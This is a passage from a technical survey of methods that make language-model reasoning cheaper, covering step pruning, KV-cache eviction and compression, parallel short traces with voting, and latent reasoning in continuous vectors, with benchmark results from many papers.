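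The accuracy losses were clearer on questions about images. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking used 60% fewer tokens on EMMA-mini, a set of visual reasoning problems, but its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%. Its accuracy fell by about 2 points on each of three other sets.

### Checks that matter only when something is wrong

Most of these methods treat a step as redundant if the model reaches the same answer without it. This is a poor test for steps that check earlier work, because they affect the answer only when an attempt contains an error.

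Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and reaches the right answer in 95 of them before checking. Checking corrects 3 of the other 5, so 98 attempts end correctly. A pruning method that keeps only correct traces would classify the check as unnecessary in 95 of these 98, or 97%. But a model that stopped checking would be right in 95 attempts instead of 98.

Real traces show a similar pattern. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied what eight reasoning models wrote after their first candidate answer to mathematics problems. More than 90% of this further reasoning left the correctness of the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The further reasoning used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Developers may accept losing that accuracy to save the tokens.

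Text that only confirms an answer may also be useful for training. Kang and colleagues made six training sets of 28 million tokens each by cutting correct traces at the first through sixth appearances of a candidate answer. They used each set to fine-tune two models that did not yet write long traces. Models trained on traces cut at the sixth answer scored 4 points higher than those trained on traces cut at the first, even though their training set covered only half as many problems. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, not from more corrections. The result may not carry over to models that already reason at length, but it shows that a step can be unnecessary for the answer and still help a model learn.

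The wording of a checking step does not reliably show whether it matters. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by letting the model continue many times from the points before and after it. In one geometry solution, two checking steps began by suggesting there might be an error. The first did not change the chance of reaching the correct final answer. The second exposed a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues also trained a model to pick out the important steps from the text. It did reasonably well on wrong responses but poorly on correct ones, the kind pruning methods use.

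Deletion can also make an essential step look unimportant. If the software removes "60 / 0.75 = 80" from the jacket trace, the check that follows still contains 80, so the model's confidence in the answer barely falls. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) avoid this by having the model answer using only the text before the step. They then train a copy of the model to be less likely to write the step, and measure how much the copy's confidence in that answer differs from the original's. A large difference suggests that the answer depends on the computation behind the step.

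Scoring a trace requires a separate altered copy for each step, so Li, Bai and colleagues scored only 1,000 traces and trained a smaller model to predict which steps were important. They combined its predictions with Arora and Zanette's length penalty. In correct rollouts, training then reinforces unimportant steps less and never discourages important ones.

On six sets of mathematics problems, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4% accuracy with 6,557 tokens before training. Training with the length penalty alone raised accuracy to 73.7% and reduced token use to 4,233. Adding the step scores reduced token use by another 41%, to 2,491, with accuracy almost unchanged at 73.9%. But all 1,000 scored traces had led to correct answers, so a kind of check that mainly corrects failing attempts could still receive a low score.

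## Keeping the trace but shrinking its memory

Length penalties, early exit and pruning all change the text of the trace. Other researchers leave the text alone because they think the waste comes from remembering all of it, not from writing it. To work out ((42 + 84) × 4) − 5, for example, a model needs the steps of the addition only until it has the sum. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and also plots where a small Qwen3 model directed its attention during one trace. Most of the attention went to the beginning of the text, which includes the question, and to the latest tokens.

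A smaller cache lets a server work on more traces at once. In the tests in *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), one graphics card held 109 to 200 traces with compressed caches, compared with 20 to 28 with full ones. People can still read the whole trace, because only the stored keys and values shrink.

### How eviction works

Eviction gives each attention head a fixed number of slots for cache entries, called the budget, plus a small buffer for the newest tokens. Generation then repeats four steps:

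1. The model writes tokens as usual, and their keys and values fill the buffer.
2. When the buffer is full, the software gives each entry a score that estimates how much the model will need it later.
3. The software keeps the highest-scoring entries, up to the budget, and deletes the rest.
4. The model continues writing and can attend only to the entries that remain.

R-KV (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) has a buffer of 128 tokens and always keeps the latest 8. With a budget of 1,024, every 128 tokens it therefore chooses which 1,016 of the other 1,144 entries to keep. In Qwen3-8B, the budget and buffer together would take about 170 megabytes however long the trace, compared with 4.7 gigabytes for the full cache of a 32,000-token trace.

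Once a token is deleted from memory, the model can never attend to it again, although its text stays in the transcript. Most methods choose which tokens to delete separately for each attention head, so one head may keep a token that another has deleted.

Quantisation keeps an entry for every token but saves memory by storing the numbers at lower precision. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 makes the cache about a quarter of the size, but it still grows with every token, whereas eviction limits its size. Developers can combine the two, and *Spend Bytes on Breadth* (2026) studies the trade-off between keeping more entries and storing them more precisely. Sparse attention keeps all the entries but reads only some of them for each new token, which saves reading time but no memory.

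### Scoring the entries

An older method, SnapKV, scores an entry by how much attention it gets from the most recent tokens. Cai, Xiao and colleagues found that this works badly on reasoning traces because repeated text attracts attention from its own repetitions. In one trace, the model concluded again and again that three students were leaving early, and SnapKV filled the cache with copies of that conclusion. R-KV therefore subtracts a penalty for redundancy:

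score = λ × importance − (1 − λ) × redundancy

Importance depends on how much attention an entry receives from the latest 8 tokens. Redundancy depends on the average cosine similarity between the entry's key and the other keys in the same head, which is high when the vectors point in similar directions. An adjustment protects the most recent copies so that a repeated fact does not disappear. The constant λ is 0.1.

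DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept its full accuracy with 1,024 entries in memory on MATH-500 and 1,536 on the 2024 AIME, or 34% and 10% of the average trace length. The AIME percentage is lower mainly because the traces are five times as long. A 14-billion-parameter model needed 54% on MATH-500 and 25% on AIME.

*ThinKV* (2025) combines quantisation with eviction. It stores the more important kinds of thought at higher precision and gradually deletes cache entries from the less important ones as the trace continues. The paper reports using less than 5% of the full cache, with up to 5.8 times the throughput.

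Another method scores an entry's value as well as its key. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AvoKV-E*, found that some entries with little attention but large value vectors were harmful to delete. They rank the entries from 0 to 1 on each measure and calculate

score = 0.1 × attention − 0.9 × redundancy + 0.05 × value size

In the worked example, two entries have the same redundancy rank, 0.5. One has an attention rank of 0.33 and the smallest value, so it scores −0.42. The other has the least attention but the largest value, so it scores −0.40 and gets the last free slot.

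With 512 entries on MATH-500, AvoKV-E scored 81.4%, compared with 76.6% for R-KV and 75.6% for Yu and colleagues' reimplementation of ThinKV. The reimplementation left out ThinKV's lower precision, so it does not test the full method. Removing AvoKV-E's redundancy term lowered its accuracy by 8 points, while removing its value term lowered it by less than 3.

### Training the model to compress its own cache

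Eviction can only keep or drop existing cache entries, and the model has not learned to reason with the gaps this leaves. *ABRIDGEKV* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to write new entries that summarise the old ones.

The model writes a block of 512 tokens with an ordinary cache. The software then feeds it 256 pause tokens, extra inputs that produce no text. These attend to the block, so their keys and values can encode its content. Each layer keeps 64, 128 or 256 of the new entries, with an average of 128, and the software deletes the block's original 512 entries. The full prompt stays in the cache.

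Training uses ordinary next-token prediction, but later tokens can get information from an earlier block only through its pause tokens, so when a prediction fails for lack of information, the update changes what the pause tokens store. To divide the memory among the layers, Cai, Yang and colleagues halved one layer's share at a time and measured how much the predictions got worse. They gave the six most sensitive of the 36 layers 256 entries per block and the twelve least sensitive 64.

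On 446 competition mathematics problems, AbridgeKV scored 43.0%, and a model with the same training data and a full cache scored 43.8%. Their traces were almost equally long, at 13,257 and 13,162 tokens. On a busy server, AbridgeKV finished a problem in 31% of the time the full-cache model took. Numbering the new entries as if they came after the block, as earlier methods did, lowered accuracy by 6.2 points compared with placing them inside it.

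The summaries lose some details. Cai, Yang and colleagues inserted a random four-digit number into the model's solutions and asked the model for it up to eight blocks later. AbridgeKV recalled the number in 73% of cases, compared with 98% for the full-cache model. The method also requires fine-tuning, for which they used 2 billion tokens, and they have not tried it on a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

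Cai, Yang and colleagues describe Memento, the method that inspired AbridgeKV. The model writes a short text summary after each block of reasoning and continues from the summaries alone, which makes the peak cache about 2.5 times smaller. But preparing the training data requires a strong language model to choose the block boundaries and to write and grade the summaries.

### Whether the scores matter

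Early comparisons suggested that a good score for ranking cache entries was essential. *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) tested several eviction methods on eight sets of reasoning problems, with budgets of 128 to 512 entries. With 256 entries, DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model solved 82% of GSM8K problems using a version of SnapKV, about the same as with a full cache, but only 27% using a simple rule that keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones.

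Wang, Qiu and colleagues argue that such gaps come mostly from deleting parts of the question. Their method, Random Attention, keeps the whole prompt and deletes randomly chosen entries from the rest of the cache, separately in each attention head. They tested it on mathematics, science and programming problems with four models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The caches were about a quarter of the usual trace length, or a third for programming. In 60 comparisons with scored methods on three of the models, Random Attention was significantly better in 31 and significantly worse in one.

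They also ran each method with and without a rule that protects the prompt. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Method | MATH500, unprotected | MATH500, protected | GPQA, unprotected | GPQA, protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SnapKV | 70.3% | 82.9% | 36.9% | 49.2% |
| R-KV | 81.0% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Most recent tokens | 24.6% | 84.3% | 9.3% | 51.9% |
| Random | 45.9% | 87.4% | 23.1% | 53.0% |

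R-KV gained almost nothing from the rule because it already used its score to keep most of the question. The two methods without a score went from worst to best once the rule prevented them from losing the question. All the methods were still less accurate than the full cache, with which the model scored 93.9% on MATH500 and 56.2% on GPQA.

This probably explains much of what Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues found, since their simple rule kept only the first few tokens of the question. It does not explain why SnapKV was their best method and R-KV one of their worst, while Wang, Qiu and colleagues found the reverse. The earlier tests used much smaller budgets and stopped every response at 2,048 tokens, which would cut off many reasoning traces before the answer.

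Random deletion works because a trace contains many copies of the information the model needs. The model often restates its intermediate results, and every head stores its own version of each token. Wang, Qiu and colleagues planted a fact in real traces and controlled which of Qwen3-4B's eight key-value heads kept it. The model recalled the fact 3% of the time when only the best single head kept it, 60% of the time with two heads, and 99% of the time with all eight.

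With a budget of 1,024 and a buffer of 128, each of these copies has a 1,024 in 1,152 chance (89%) of surviving each round of random deletion. After 10 rounds, any given head has a 31% chance of still holding the entry, but there is a 95% chance that at least one of a layer's eight heads does. After 57 rounds, that second chance falls to about 1%.

A fact that the model never restates will therefore disappear. When Wang, Qiu and colleagues stated a passcode once and asked for it 57 rounds later, the model never recalled it with Random Attention, but did so 84% of the time with R-KV. They think such facts are rare in reasoning traces.

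Prefix Sliding, the method of Muennighoff and colleagues, also does without a score. It keeps the prompt and a window of the most recent tokens. They tested several window sizes on Qwen3-1.7B, with 64 attempts at each problem on the 2025 AIME. The speeds are for generating many 32,000-token texts at once:

| Window | Accuracy | Tokens per trace | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 | 27.7% | 47,643 | 8,973 |
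| 4,096 | 33.9% | 29,943 | 5,479 |
| 8,192 | 35.8% | 19,373 | 3,291 |
| Full cache | 34.2% | 19,158 | 1,477 |

With a window of 8,192 tokens, the model generated text more than twice as fast, and its accuracy and trace length hardly changed. Smaller windows sped up generation further but made the traces much longer.

The comparison by Cai, Yang and colleagues suggests the opposite. On 60 competition problems, keeping a random quarter of the cache lowered accuracy by 11.7 points, and keeping the most recent tokens lowered it by 7.1. R-KV, with a slightly larger cache, lowered it by only 1.2 points on the full set of 446 problems.

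The methods delete entries differently, which may explain part of this disagreement. Cai, Yang and colleagues kept 128 entries from every finished block of 512, so three-quarters of the text just before the current block was already gone. Random Attention thins recent text much more slowly. With its AIME budget of 4,096 entries and a buffer of 128, a token written 1,000 tokens ago would still be in a given head's cache almost 80% of the time. The two groups also used different models.

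The results suggest that an eviction method should first protect the prompt and the recent text. A score may then help keep facts that the model states only once. A recent method, *RoCoKV* (2026), combines a redundancy penalty with a rule that adjusts how much to delete based on how uncertain the model is.

Scoring also takes time. On a server handling many requests at once, Random Attention generated 32% to 43% more tokens per second than TriAttention, the most accurate scored method in the comparison. Scoring takes only a millisecond or two per layer, but every request in the batch has to wait while the software compresses one of them.

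### Longer traces from smaller caches

Deleting cache entries can make a model write more. In *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-KV on MATH-500 with a cache a quarter of the full size. Traces became 38.8% longer for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 79.0% longer for its 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

A likely reason is that the model redoes work it can no longer look up. If it has deleted its entries for "60 / 0.75 = 80" by the time it needs the price in the jacket problem, it has to divide again, even though the calculation is still in the transcript. It may also lose track of which approaches it has already tried and repeat them. Yu and colleagues found that with R-KV and 512 entries, the model reached the 32,000-token limit on 78 of 500 MATH-500 problems, compared with almost none with a full cache.

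The extra tokens cancel part of the saving. The total number of entries read grows with the square of the trace's length. If the cache always holds a quarter of the entries but the trace becomes g times as long, the total relative to a full cache is

0.25 × g²

| | 7-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens, full cache | 3,269 | 4,410 |
| Tokens, R-KV | 4,538 | 7,892 |
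| Entries read, compared with full cache | 48% | 80% |
| Accuracy, full cache | 87.8% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy, R-KV | 89.0% | 61.0% |

Without the lengthening, both models would have read 25% as many entries as with a full cache. If a trace doubled in length, the saving would disappear. With a fixed budget of a quarter of the average full trace, the two models would read about 63% and 83% as many entries. In either case, each extra token also requires another pass through the model's weights, and a smaller cache doesn't reduce that computation.

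The measured times show the same effect. Averaged over six sets of problems, R-KV reduced the time per problem by only 13% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% for the 8-billion-parameter one. But it cut the larger model's peak memory use on the 2025 AIME from 28.8 to 20.7 gigabytes.

The loss of accuracy on MATH-500 may be specific to this setup. Yu and colleagues measured 81.2% for R-KV with the same 8-billion-parameter model and 1,024 entries, close to a quarter of the average trace. Cai, Yang and colleagues also found little loss of accuracy with 4,096 entries, but traces were 40% longer with R-KV than with a full cache, and problems took more time to finish.

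That finding is compatible with the 6.6-fold increase in throughput that Cai, Xiao and colleagues report for R-KV. Throughput is measured in tokens per second, so it includes tokens the model generates while repeating its work. The speed tests of Random Attention have a similar limitation because every response was 32,000 tokens long, whatever the method.

ReCo, a system by Zhu and colleagues, controls the cache and the trace together. After each step, a small model estimates how likely the trace is to succeed. When the estimate is high, ReCo deletes more of the cache and discourages words such as "wait", and it ends the trace once the model is confident in a trial answer. With the 7-billion-parameter model, ReCo used 65% fewer tokens than a full trace and took less than half the time, while average accuracy fell from 61.9% to 60.0%.

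### Code, agents and larger models

Most of these results come from mathematics problems and from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The largest model tested had 32 billion. The evidence for AvoKV-E comes from two sets of mathematics problems, and Yu and colleagues did not measure throughput.

Programming is harder for these methods. The prompts in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, average 557 tokens, and the longest take up to half of Random Attention's budget before the model has written anything. Random Attention's one significant loss was on LiveCodeBench, where Qwen3-32B scored 80.6% with it and 83.4% with TriAttention. Prefix Sliding needed a window of at least 16,384 tokens to match a full cache on the same problems. Muennighoff and colleagues think this is because the model starts writing a function, then reasons in comments for thousands of tokens, by which point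 the start of the function has left the window.

Agents, which use tools such as web browsers and file systems, may be harder still. A long web page could fill the whole window and push out the model's earlier reasoning. A file's contents or a user's later instruction may also appear only once, like the passcode that Random Attention never retrieved.

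## Skipping long thinking and sampling many short traces

A smaller KV cache saves memory, but the user still waits for one long trace to finish. Some researchers prefer to use the tokens for several short attempts at the same problem and choose among the answers. The attempts can run at the same time, so the answer arrives sooner, and a mistake in one does not affect the others. Critics reply that some problems need one long line of reasoning.

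### Total tokens and waiting time

Suppose a model can write either one trace of 16,000 tokens or eight of 2,000, and the server produces 50 tokens per second for each trace.

| | One trace of 16,000 | Eight traces of 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total tokens | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Waiting time | 320 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Cache entries read | 128 million | 16 million |
| Largest cache | 16,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |

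A company that charges by the token would charge the same for eight 2,000-token traces as for one 16,000-token trace. The eight traces finish in an eighth of the time, but only if the server has room to run them together. They also require less reading from the cache, because each token attends to at most 2,000 others. The caches reach the same total size, though the eight traces occupy the memory for only 40 seconds.

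In practice the attempts differ in length, and as *Second Thought* (2026) points out, the slowest one determines the wait.

### Skipping the trace

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, skip the trace by starting the model's response with the marker that opens the trace, the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and the marker that closes it. The model then goes straight to its solution. They call this NoThinking, although the model still sets out the steps of its solution, without the long search that usually comes first.

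Most tests of NoThinking used DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. With no token limit, NoThinking used between a fifth and a half as many tokens as ordinary thinking. The results were scored by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. NoThinking matched ordinary thinking on two theorem-proving benchmarks. On the other benchmarks it was less accurate with a single attempt, but the gap closed as k grew.

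Ma and colleagues then limited both modes to the same token budget. With about 700 tokens on the 2023 AMC, NoThinking scored 51.3% and ordinary thinking 28.9%. With about 3,500 tokens, ordinary thinking usually did better on a single attempt, while NoThinking had the higher pass@k with two or more attempts.

The 700-token test puts ordinary thinking at a disadvantage because it cuts off traces that would normally run to thousands of tokens. A model trained for short budgets, such as L1, would be a stronger baseline.

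Running NoThinking attempts in parallel gave the best results. On theorems written in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs, parallel sampling matched full thinking with a seventh of the waiting time and a quarter of the tokens. On OlympiadBench it scored 55.8%, compared with 54.1% for one full trace, with a ninth of the waiting time. The method did less well on LiveCodeBench, where skipping the trace saved few tokens.

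*AdaptThink* (2025) found that thinking brings notable benefits only on hard problems, and uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to skip it.

### Stopping when the first few traces finish

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, let the model think but do not wait for its slowest attempts. They sampled 20 responses to each question from four models and compared the shortest, a random one and the longest. These are the averages for three mathematics competitions, with thinking tokens in brackets:

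| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% (7,083) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

Difficulty may explain both the extra length and the errors, but a method that chooses among attempts needs only the correlation. Theirs, short-m@k, has three steps:

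1. Start k attempts at the same time.
2. Stop them all as soon as m have finished thinking.
3. Return the most common answer among those m, breaking ties in favour of the shortest trace.

Suppose the eight traces have 1,000, 1,200, 1,500, 1,800, 2,000, 2,200, 2,800 and 3,500 tokens, which still add up to 16,000. An ordinary vote takes 70 seconds because the longest trace has to finish first. With m = 3, the server stops after 30 seconds, when the third trace ends. By then the model has written 1,000 + 1,200 + 6 × 1,500 = 11,200 tokens. With m = 1, it stops after 20 seconds and 8,000 tokens.

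In the experiments, taking the first finished attempt matched majority voting with up to 40% fewer thinking tokens. With more attempts, majority voting did better on three of the four models. Voting among only the first three to finish beat majority voting over all attempts at every token budget and took up to 33% less time. The savings were smaller when the attempts ran one after another.

These results do not support a fixed short limit on trace length. Models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on hard questions as on easy ones, and short-m@k allows for this because it waits for some attempts to finish. Even the shortest traces from DeepSeek-R1 averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

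### How much a vote can add

Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that exactly j of n attempts are right is

C(n, j) × 0.6ʲ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j attempts from n. With eight attempts, the chance of five or more right answers is 59%, and the chance of a four-four split is 23%. If a coin toss settles ties, the vote is right 71% of the time. This assumes that all the wrong attempts agree with each other. If they all give different answers, two right attempts are enough to win, and the vote is right 99% of the time.

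But if one attempt at a problem fails, the others often fail too. Suppose the model has an 80% chance on half the problems and a 40% chance on the rest, for an average of 60%. If wrong attempts all give the same answer, a vote of eight raises accuracy on the first half to 97% but lowers it on the second half to 29%. The average is then 63%, compared with 71% if every problem had a 60% chance. As the number of attempts grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, so the average falls toward 50%, which is worse than a single attempt. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the accuracy of a large vote approaches the share of cases in which one attempt is right more than half the time.

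A common formula expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of attempts and ρ is the correlation between them. In the example, ρ is about 0.17, so eight attempts are equivalent to 3.7 independent ones, and adding more attempts can't raise that figure above six.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports that the measured correlations between attempts for several models were all negative, which would mean that shared errors do not reduce the benefit of voting. The calculation cannot show this, because it estimates each problem's success rate and correlation from the same votes. With N attempts, the result is always −1 / (N − 1), whatever the split between right and wrong answers. For eight attempts that is −0.143, the value in the paper.

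Voting can lower accuracy when samples share the same errors. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers to each GPQA question from Qwen2.5-7B, a model without reasoning training. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions, although large gains on a few others raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, thinking made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, the chance of a match rose from 14% to 26%. This favours NoThinking, because voting discards scattered errors more easily. But thinking also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Longer traces can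 therefore make the most common answer more reliable, as Nohara and colleagues also found.

### Choosing by confidence or with a checker

A model's confidence can also guide the choice. Ma and colleagues scored each response by how far the model's predictions were from giving every token the same probability. They then either took the most confident response or gave confident responses more weight in a vote. The results for NoThinking were:

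| Selection | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most confident response | 20.0% | 20.0% | 57.5% |
| Majority vote | 46.7% | 33.3% | 77.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 50.0% | 33.3% | 85.0% |
| At least one response right | 77.3% | 53.7% | 95.0% |

The weighted vote's advantage comes from solving one more problem on the 2024 AIME and three more on the AMC. In Althoubi's larger test, weighted voting was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark.

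The last row of the table shows what a perfect checker could achieve. A perfect checker succeeds if any attempt is right, even if a wrong answer is more common. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of eight is right is 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%, while a majority vote would almost always fail if the wrong answers agreed. Checkers therefore help most on hard problems in formal mathematics and programming, where software can verify a proof or run a program. Software usually can't check a competition answer that is just a number in this way.

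Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five low-cost models each write three programs for each of 100 tasks. Of the 500 sets of three, 457 contained at least one correct program. Selecting a program by running the example tests in the task description yielded a correct one 453 times. Having the model choose among its own programs yielded a correct one only 376 times, largely because the model often failed to return a choice. Using the first program in those cases raised the total to 437.

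In mathematics, where there were no tests to run, judging with the same fallback gave 186 correct answers and voting gave 182, a difference too small to show which is better. Adding more judges may not help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was only about as useful as 2.2 independent judges because the models made the same mistakes.

### The case for one longer trace

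A model can correct its earlier reasoning if it continues from it instead of starting again. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared sequential and parallel attempts at equal token budgets. In the parallel version, a model made three, six or nine separate attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each. In the sequential version, it made the same number of attempts one after another, and each prompt included the earlier reasoning. The sequential version did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on the 2025 AIME, where the model scored 76.7% with six sequential attempts and 30.0% with six separate ones.

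The 4,096-token limit probably explains much of that gap. A separate attempt that reaches the limit is lost, while a sequential one can continue in the next step. Hassid and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens per attempt and left unfinished traces out of their comparison of lengths. With gpt-oss-120b, the gap on the same exam was much smaller (60.0% to 53.3%). With six attempts, the sequential version also takes up to six times as long, because the attempts can't run at the same time.

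Some problems cannot be solved by short attempts, however many a model makes. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study a puzzle with two separate paths of points, in which the model has to find which of two endpoints connects to a given start. The input lists the links in random order, so the model has to follow them one by one. They prove that if each path has length 20, a method that looks up 19 points can always find the answer, but one that looks up nine or fewer is right exactly half the time, and taking a vote among a thousand such attempts does not improve on that.

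On a harder version with forks in the paths, the number of short attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of forks. The proof assumes that each step of a trace looks up the neighbours of one point, which simplifies what a real model does. But experiments with three 32-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. The models' accuracy was close to chance until a trace had about 1,000 tokens, and voting among several traces helped only from that length on.

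Long chains of dependent steps are also difficult outside such artificial puzzles. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that generates many candidate solutions to visual puzzles. In 21 of its 39 failures, none of the candidates was correct, so better selection could not have helped. Many of those puzzles seemed to require applying several ideas in sequence. In another 17, the system generated a correct candidate but chose a wrong one.

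### When more attempts are worthwhile

Extra attempts help most when each one is long enough to have a reasonable chance of success. Nitarach ran gpt-oss-20b on 50 olympiad problems with a five-hour limit. With eight attempts per problem, the model solved 31 on average. With 32 attempts, each had less time, the chance of success per attempt fell from 61% to 52%, and the model solved 26.

Even with tests to select the answer, the better choice varies between sets of programming problems. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight attempts without reasoning with one reasoning attempt:

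| Benchmark | Accuracy of eight attempts | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP+ | 0.2 points lower | About 2.3 times faster |
| HumanEval+ | 1.3 points lower | 1.64 times slower |
| LiveCodeBench | 1.3 points higher | Similar |

A single attempt from a stronger model can also be cheaper and more accurate than several attempts from a weaker one. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made three attempts at each of 60 mathematics problems and then judged its own answers. It solved 52 problems and cost $0.176 per problem at the peak price. Claude Opus 5.5 made one attempt at each problem, solved 57, and cost $0.103 per problem.

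Sampling many attempts is harder with agents because their actions change files or accounts, so software cannot simply discard a bad attempt and start again. Yang and colleagues had models draft several plans and carry out one of them. This lowered average success on 160 app-based tasks by more than 4 percentage points. Many runs failed before any action because the model did not produce a usable plan or choice, so the result is weak evidence about how well comparing plans would work if models could draft and choose plans reliably.

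### Models that branch and merge

Developers can also train a model to split its reasoning into parallel branches and then combine them. In *Parason* (2026), the branches work on different subtasks or try different approaches to the same problem. The paper counts only the longest branch when measuring latency, so lower latency does not necessarily mean less computation.

The branches are useful only if they differ. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) examined 1,156 places where a model trained with an earlier method had split its reasoning in two, and found that the branches often followed the same approach. *OPE* (2026) has the model write different outlines first, and reports the largest gains on the hardest mathematics problems. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) monitors all the branches together. On two small Qwen3 models, it was more accurate than ordinary voting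 while using no more tokens.

Branching can also allow more reasoning than is practical in one trace. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that when responses to programming problems averaged about 100,000 tokens, a single training step took four hours on 256 graphics cards. The paper's system therefore spreads the work over separate threads, each of which checks and revises its own solution several times.

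The Ultra setting of OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also uses four subagents in parallel to work faster. Raschka expects Ultra's benchmark scores to be similar to those of the Max setting.

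## Reasoning in continuous vectors instead of words

In latent reasoning, the model carries its intermediate steps in hidden vectors instead of words and writes only the answer, or only the parts of the trace that need exact wording. Length penalties, pruning and the use of several short traces all keep the reasoning in words. Nearly all the evidence on latent reasoning comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of it from school arithmetic.

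### The case for vectors

To write a token, a model reduces a hidden vector of a thousand or more numbers to one entry in its vocabulary. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, compare how much information can pass through each channel:

written trace: at most N × log₂(V) bits

latent trace: at most K × d × B bits

The most information a token can carry depends on the size of the vocabulary, and the most a vector can carry depends on how many numbers it contains and how many bits of each are reliable. Llama-3.2-1B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers, so one token carries at most 17 bits. Even if only one bit of each number were reliable, one vector could carry 2,048 bits, about as much as 120 tokens.

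These are upper limits, and Chen and colleagues warn that a vector can just as well fill up with noise or irrelevant correlations.

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) add two arguments for using vectors in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. The first is that the model spends about the same computation on every token, although most tokens in a trace only make the text fluent and a few require difficult planning. The second is that a vector may keep several ways forward open, while a written token commits the model to one.

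### How Coconut works

Hao and colleagues call their method Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Normally the last hidden state only serves to choose a token, and the vector for that token becomes the next input. Coconut skips the token:

1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that opens the latent phase.
2. The last hidden state at that position becomes the input for the next position. This vector is a continuous thought.
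3. The model repeats this a fixed number of times, for example six.
4. The software inserts a closing marker, and the model writes its answer in words.

Each thought takes one pass through the network, just as a token does, so Coconut saves time only if it needs fewer thoughts than tokens.

The model learns this in stages. It first trains on written traces, and each new stage replaces one more written step with continuous thoughts. With two thoughts per step, the jacket problem would go through these stages:

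| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, then 60 / 0.75 = 80 |
| 1 | two thoughts, then 60 / 0.75 = 80 |
| 2 | four thoughts |

The training loss covers only the remaining text, so in stage 1 the thoughts need only help the model predict "60 / 0.75 = 80" and the answer; they don't have to reproduce "1 − 0.25 = 0.75".

Coconut needs to be trained in stages. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained it on questions and answers alone, it did no better than a model that answers directly. Chen and colleagues traced a similar failure to the training signal, which reached the first thought but faded at the later ones. The model learned little about how to produce those later thoughts, and the vectors drifted away from the region that it uses for words.

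### Holding several paths at once

Suppose a puzzle has these links: A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, and C leads to F and G. The question is whether A leads to G or to H. A written trace has to follow either B or C first, with nothing to indicate which is right. If it takes the branches in alphabetical order, it visits B, D, E, C, F and G one after another.

A vector can hold a weighted mixture instead. Give each point its own vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Following every link at once gives:

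first thought = 0.5 b + 0.5 c

second thought = 0.25 d + 0.25 e + 0.25 f + 0.25 g

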